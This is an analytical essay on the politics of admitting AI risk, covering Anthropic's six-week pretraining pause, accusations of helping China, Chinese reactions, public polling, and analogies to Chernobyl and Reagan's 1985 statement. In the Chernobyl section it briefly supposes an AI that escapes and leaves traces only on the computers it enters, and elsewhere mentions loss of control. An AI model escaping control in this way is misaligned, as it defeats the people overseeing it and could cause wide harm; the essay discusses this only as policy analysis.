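*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He reasoned that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. Anthropic was therefore taking a bigger risk of losing ground to OpenAI or Google than to any Chinese company.

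Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Other news may have moved the price, and the company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks.

### Whether critics used China against them

The accusation of helping China came within two days of Amodei's September essay. On 14 September, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). The same day, he called the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX", as Altoona Mirror's *Trump calls data center concerns a ‘conspiracy’* (2026) reported. The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said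 a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge to China, according to Qi. Amodei's essay had ruled out a moratorium. Leavy (2026) made the accusation in the headline of an article in the British online magazine UnHerd, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Other critics made arguments that had little to do with China. David Sacks told Amodei and the other company leaders that they set the pace themselves, and that if they didn't want superintelligence they could "agree not to build it", the Associated Press reported. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks the danger is greater than Amodei does, called Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the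 Frontier Essay* (2026). Trump's allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Democrats did not call the admission soft. Hakeem Jeffries, the senior Democrat in the House, cited the company leaders' warnings as a reason to slow AI development. So if Trump had admitted the risk in September, Democrats would have been unlikely to attack him for weakness towards China and more likely to ask why he had done so little. It was an election year, and voters were already angry about data centers. Some of his supporters might have called him soft, though his long record of hostility to Chinese trade practices would have given him some protection.

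The people who had spoken up didn't suffer much for it either. Altman and Musk had both agreed with Amodei in public, and they attended the White House dinner for Xi on 24 September, according to ABC News. Five days after the dinner, Anthropic and OpenAI executives signed Trump's accord on AI safety, which recommended some of the outside checks that Amodei wanted. Critics used China to argue against a slowdown and seem to have kept it voluntary, but its supporters didn't fall out of favour.

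Amodei had expected the objection. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down, Qi reported. His answer was to keep restricting China's access to chips. In the second essay, according to Mowshowitz, he argued that America had other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he backed three bills on chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that America could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He also asked why Americans should expect to control an AI so powerful that it made factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

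### Why Beijing wasn't convinced

Amodei's support for chip controls protected him from being called soft on China, but it also convinced many people in China that his warning was a trick. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the state-backed Global Times as saying that the true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". Li Yong, a trade researcher, told the Global Times that the slowdown was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. That same week, China's standards committee published a framework describing many of the dangers Amodei feared, which is what one would expect if Chinese commentators distrusted Amodei more than they doubted his warning.

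People who think a slowdown is fake can't plan to exploit it, so this kind of suspicion makes exploitation less likely. No Chinese official publicly treated Amodei's essay as a chance to overtake America. Officials might have kept such a plan to themselves, but the experts who spoke publicly mostly assumed American companies would continue at full speed.

The distrust extended beyond state media. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post that spread widely in China. He expected AI to match his skill at writing low-level software within six months to a year. He kept building it because other companies would anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates the post and notes Liu's distrust of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu wanted the best AI to be cheap and open so a few companies couldn't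 keep it to themselves. He was one employee writing about jobs and inequality, not catastrophe, but he gave nearly the same excuse for racing that American companies give.

Disbelief in a warning mainly harms cooperation. The Global Times's mockery did not set back Anthropic's technical work, but it would have made it harder that week for a Chinese official to support a joint slowdown. The next American who warns of an accident may also find it harder to be believed.

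### When an admission is a costly signal

An admission is a costly signal if someone who didn't mean it would lose by making it. Suppose a slowdown costs a company 8 and brings it credibility worth 5. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would lose 3, so it won't slow down. A company that does believe in it also values the extra safety, say at 6, and comes out 3 ahead. Observers can then infer from the slowdown that the company is sincere.

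But if investors reward the announcement with another 4, the insincere company gains 1 and the slowdown doesn't prove sincerity. The rise in Anthropic's share price therefore gives doubters a reason to think that a company could profit from a warning it didn't believe, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere. Moving more than 100 engineers away from more capable models is harder to explain as publicity, because the company loses their work on those models while they are away.

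The recipient of the signal also has to see that the sender is giving something up. If Amodei's chip proposals slowed China by ten weeks and Anthropic waited for six, the American lead would grow by four weeks. To Beijing, that would look like an American advantage presented as a safety measure. A six-week delay without any demand on China would have been more convincing there, but it would have made Amodei easier to attack in Washington.

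The political scientist James Fearon distinguished between giving something up at once ("sinking costs") and making a promise harder to break later ("tying hands"). Anthropic did some of both. It gave up six weeks, and Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. If Anthropic starts training in January without giving evidence of progress, reporters and its own staff will notice. The outside evaluators make the promise more credible, at least to Americans who trust them. Chinese officials have no evaluators inside Anthropic and have to rely on what it publishes.

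The same tests apply to governments. A president gives up nothing by calling for human control of AI. Keeping an American model off the market for months while a Chinese company releases an equivalent is a major sacrifice, and it brings little benefit unless the model really is dangerous.

### What Americans tell pollsters

An accusation of softness hurts a politician only if enough voters agree with it. American polls suggest that most voters don't see safety rules as a surrender to China, but none of the polls below can show how much mentioning a rival changes people's minds.

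| Poll | Sample | Choice or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and how companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |
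| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | About 1,000 people | A careful, controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose care |
| AI Policy Institute, same poll | About 1,000 people | Use America's lead to stop any country from building a very powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% for stopping everyone, 23% for outpacing China |

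Gallup's result is the most persuasive because the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete with China, paid for the survey and had no obvious reason to want that answer. Most people in the same survey also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. They evidently wanted America to have both the lead and the rules, but the question didn't include the possibility that China might catch up.

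The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules, and the AI Policy Institute's wording favoured caution. It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone who wanted to be tough on China could readily choose it. The option of stopping every country from building a very powerful AI also assumed that America would use its lead to stop them, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan than to a mutual slowdown.

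The 80% in Gallup's poll and the 75% in the poll that mentioned being the first country come from different samples, years and sets of choices, so the five-percentage-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much rivalry reduces support for caution. A survey experiment could measure the effect by asking half of the respondents Gallup's question and the other half the same question with a sentence saying that China would not slow down. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75%. Gallup's sample was large enough for that, but Gallup gave everyone the same choice.

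Even a good experiment would measure only a first reaction. A candidate might lose more support after weeks of advertisements about China than a survey would show after respondents read one sentence. Voters may also agree with safety rules without caring enough to vote on them. Still, an American politician who wanted to admit the risk would start with most of the public, including Republicans, on their side.

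### Chinese opinion and its limits

Surveys usually find that people in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In an Ipsos survey published in 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The question did not cover catastrophe or the United States.

In spring 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Zeng Yi's research group asked more directly about a slowdown. Only about a quarter of the roughly 500 Chinese respondents supported the pause, but about nine in ten wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large AI model. The sample wasn't nationally representative, and the proposal came from American campaigners and concerned a model that most people in China couldn't officially use. If the result is at all typical, Chinese people might accept strict rules far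 more readily than a pause. This is also roughly the government's position.

Ipsos surveys people online, and it warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Political caution is a bigger problem. In a study in *The China Quarterly*, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked Chinese citizens directly whether they supported the Communist Party, and more than 90% said yes. They then used a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Some people got a list that included support for the party, and others got the same list without it. The difference between the two groups' averages put support between 50% and 70%. AI is a less sensitive subject than the party, but the state has made it a national priority, and some respondents may hesitate to sound negative about it.

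Chinese leaders don't have to win elections. A Chinese official who warns about AI has less to fear from the public than from superiors who want growth, or from colleagues who say the official is repeating an American argument for containment, and opinion polls can't measure either of these pressures.

### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union is the best-known example of a government that feared admitting a technological disaster. A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the government at first told neither the public nor its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than a thousand kilometres away detected the radiation, and Swedish diplomats began asking questions. Soviet television did not broadcast a statement until that evening, and it was only a few sentences long. Mikhail Gorbachev waited until 14 May to address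 the country, and in his address he accused Western governments and media of lying about the accident.

After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet leaders worried about panic at home and propaganda abroad. Their silence probably got them worse publicity than an early admission would have, because Sweden exposed them. It also harmed their own people, as children went on drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed in childhood or adolescence, and UN scientists attribute a large share of them to the milk.

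Secrecy had also helped cause the accident. Soviet specialists had known since at least 1983 that lowering the control rods, which normally slows the reaction, could briefly speed it up in this type of reactor, but nobody had properly explained this to the operators at Chernobyl. An AI laboratory that hides a near miss may likewise keep the lesson from other laboratories in its own country.

That August, Valery Legasov, a senior Soviet chemist, gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unexpectedly candid account of the accident. Many were impressed, and within weeks governments agreed on a convention that obliges countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. No rival took advantage of the admission. But the Soviet account blamed the operators far more than the reactor's design. The country was still running more than a dozen reactors of the same type,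 and fully admitting the design's flaws would have raised the question of whether to shut them down. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in one AI model might stay quiet for the same reason if hospitals and ministries already depended on similar models.

The comparison with Chernobyl has limits. Radiation drifted over Sweden, where anyone with a detector could find it, but an AI that escapes may leave traces only on the computers it enters, so a government might hide an accident for much longer. The United States and the Soviet Union were also not racing to build power stations, as the United States and China are racing to build AI. An American government that described exactly how its best model had gone wrong might reveal something to China about how the model worked. Finally, Soviet leaders were dealing with an accident that had already happened, while the AI catastrophe that people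 fear most has not.

### The statement of 1985

In a radio address in April 1982, while he was greatly expanding the American armed forces, Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The phrase is usually remembered from the joint statement he and Gorbachev made in Geneva in November 1985. The Soviet Union gained no visible advantage when Reagan said it alone in 1982.

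Ronald Reagan's diary shows that he considered the danger of seeming weak. In November 1983, after a period of severe tension, he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that Americans should tell them nobody intended to do so, "without being in any way soft on them". Two months later he made his private worry public in the State of the Union address, repeating his line about nuclear war, this time to the Soviet people.

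The joint statement helped Reagan reassure allies and a large American movement against nuclear weapons, and it helped Gorbachev seek better relations so that he could spend less on the military. Neither had to give up any missiles for it. The statement also conveyed some information, because hawks in each country had accused the other side of planning to fight and win a nuclear war.

Critics accused Reagan of softness much more two years later, when he signed a treaty eliminating an entire class of missiles, than they had after his admission. Howard Phillips, a conservative campaigner, called him a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. The Senate still approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist probably helped, which matches the expectation in the table for a politician known to be tough.

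The example is less encouraging for AI. By 1985 each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither had much to gain from a nuclear war, whether or not it said so. A country that leads in AI may still hope to win. A leader can also refuse to start a nuclear war and keep every warhead, but a promise can't prevent an AI accident while companies train more powerful models. And Reagan and Gorbachev didn't need to be persuaded that nuclear weapons worked, while officials still argue over whether the worst AI disasters are possible.

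### How warnings can bring influence

Governments compete to talk about the risk, so admitting it does not always look weak. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. The following week he hosted the Bletchley summit. Britain had no frontier developer comparable to the largest American companies, yet it brought the American and Chinese governments together and founded an institute that now tests both countries' models. Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, attacked him for inviting China, not for acknowledging the risk.

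China's proposals for governing AI have brought it similar opportunities, especially among developing countries. Company leaders have also benefited, gaining a platform that few companies get. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News.

Warning that a model is dangerous can also be a way of boasting, because it implies that the model is powerful. Amodei's Chinese critics were not alone in suspecting a commercial motive. People's Daily Online reported that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had accused him of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Warnings can be sincere and still benefit the person who makes them. But if they bring such benefits, the United States has the most to boast about because it has the most capable models, so a general fear of looking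 weak is not enough to explain American silence.

People are rewarded mostly for naming the risk in general terms or asking others to act. Sunak was not talking about a British model, and Xi has not said that a Chinese one might escape. Saying that one's own systems could cause a disaster brings less prestige and invites awkward questions about why they are still running. Governments have therefore had good reasons to acknowledge the risk in general, but fewer to admit that their own systems pose it.

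### Leaders who don't believe it

The simplest explanation for a leader's silence is that he doesn't think the danger is real, and this fits Trump better than strategic caution does. A president who feared AI and wanted to hide his fear from China could have given a bland answer about American leadership. Instead, Trump posted that the danger was a hoax, which his critics could quote after any serious accident. He also kept saying it after Xi had publicly called for measures to prevent a loss of control, when an American admission would no longer have been one-sided.

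Officials who doubt some AI risks can still take others seriously. The German Marshall Fund describes the administration's system for reviewing models before release as "strident, if nominally" voluntary, so officials evidently worry about some dangers, above all the hacking they have already seen. Chinese experts who give loss of control a low priority make a similar distinction.

Rivalry can lead leaders to disbelieve the risk as well as to keep quiet about it. A leader who accepted that AI might kill millions would have to justify racing anyway, or slow down and be accused of helping China. It is more comfortable to decide that the warnings are exaggerated. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and the person doing it may be sincere. So even a sincere denial from Trump wouldn't prove that rivalry with China hadn't influenced his view.

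Historians may eventually find a private record like Reagan's diary. Until then, the most revealing evidence would be how each leader acted if he could be sure of the other's restraint. If Beijing accepted a limit that American inspectors could check and Trump still called the danger a hoax, fear of being exploited by China could not be his reason.
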